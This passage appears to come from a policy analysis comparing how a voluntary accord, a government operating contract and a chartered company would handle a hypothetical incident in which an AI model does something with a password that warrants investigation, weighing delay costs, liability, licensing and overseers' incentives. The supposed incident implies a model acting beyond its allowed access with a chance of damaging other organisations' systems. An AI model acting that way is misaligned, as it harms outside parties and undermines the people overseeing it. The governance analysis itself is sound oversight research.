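The engineer can block the password in a few minutes, but finding out why the model did this would mean stopping the experiments for three weeks. The schedule has no slack, so the laboratory would miss the deadline by three weeks, at a cost of $100 million a week, or $300 million in all. If the work continues without an investigation, there is a 4% chance that the model will later do $20 billion of damage to other organisations' systems. That is an expected loss of $800 million, so society as a whole would be better off with the delay.

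| | Voluntary accord | Operating contract | Chartered company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the computers and model | Private company | Government | Company with private shareholders |
| Who learns after the engineer | Safety team, then perhaps the board committee, auditor and task force | Contractor's managers, then the government field office if they report it | Managers, then the board and the licensing regulator if they report it |
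| Who can halt the work | Managers and the board | Contractor and the department that owns the laboratory | Managers, the board and the regulator |
| Who pays for the delay | Shareholders | Mostly taxpayers | Shareholders |
| Who pays for the damage | Victims, and shareholders if the victims win in court | Taxpayers, through an indemnity | Victims and shareholders, with taxpayers behind them if the company is too important to fail |

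**Voluntary accord.** Suppose the company expects the courts to make it pay for a quarter of any damage. Its expected loss from continuing is then $200 million, which is less than the $300 million the delay would cost. It would gain by stopping only if it expected to pay more than 37.5% of the damage. Unlike most nuclear contractors, a large AI company could afford a $20 billion judgment, so clear liability rules might do more good in an AI project than at Los Alamos. The managers might also stop because they were worried about their reputation or thought it was right.

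If they decide to continue, the engineer can go to the safety team, and the team can go to the board committee. An evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic might also notice the logs. None of these outsiders could halt the work. The task force expects a report, but the accord sets no penalty for not submitting one.

**Operating contract.** The contractor loses $20 million of its award fee if it misses the deadline. It is indemnified against the damage from a disaster, but would lose a contract worth $400 million in future fees. A 4% chance of that is an expected loss of $16 million, so the contractor does slightly better by continuing than by missing the deadline. It might also classify the incident as minor, as some contractors did at the nuclear sites.

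The department could order a halt the same day because it owns the computers. It would also bear most of the losses from a disaster, which should make it cautious. But the officials who receive the report may be the ones who promised the President a working model by the deadline, and they would not bear those losses personally. An overseer who reported to someone other than these officials would be most valuable here.

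The chartered company has the same financial reasons to continue as the private one, but it also needs a federal licence to train and use its models. If the regulator discovers that the company hid the incident, it can suspend the licence for 13 weeks, which would cost the company $1.3 billion. Continuing would save the company $100 million, the difference between the cost of the delay and its expected share of the damage. The expected loss from a suspension exceeds that saving if the chance of discovery is more than about 8%. Inspectors who visited regularly and could read the logs might well raise the chance above that level.

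Directors appointed by the President, like those at Comsat, would not help much unless the charter required them to report what they learned. The licence would not help either if the government depended entirely on this company, because the regulator would hesitate to suspend it. Congress could require the same licence of an ordinary private company, and the licence would work better if the government had several companies to choose from.

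The features Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would change the sequence in all three designs. The engineer could stop the model at once, the audit and risk teams would have an explanation within about an hour, and the laboratory would need the board's approval to restart. The board would still face a hard decision, because current tests could not reliably distinguish a 4% chance of disaster from a 1% chance. At 1%, the expected damage would fall to $200 million and the full delay would cost more than it saved. The board could begin with a one-week halt, costing $100 million, and ask the investigators whether the model had done anything similar before.
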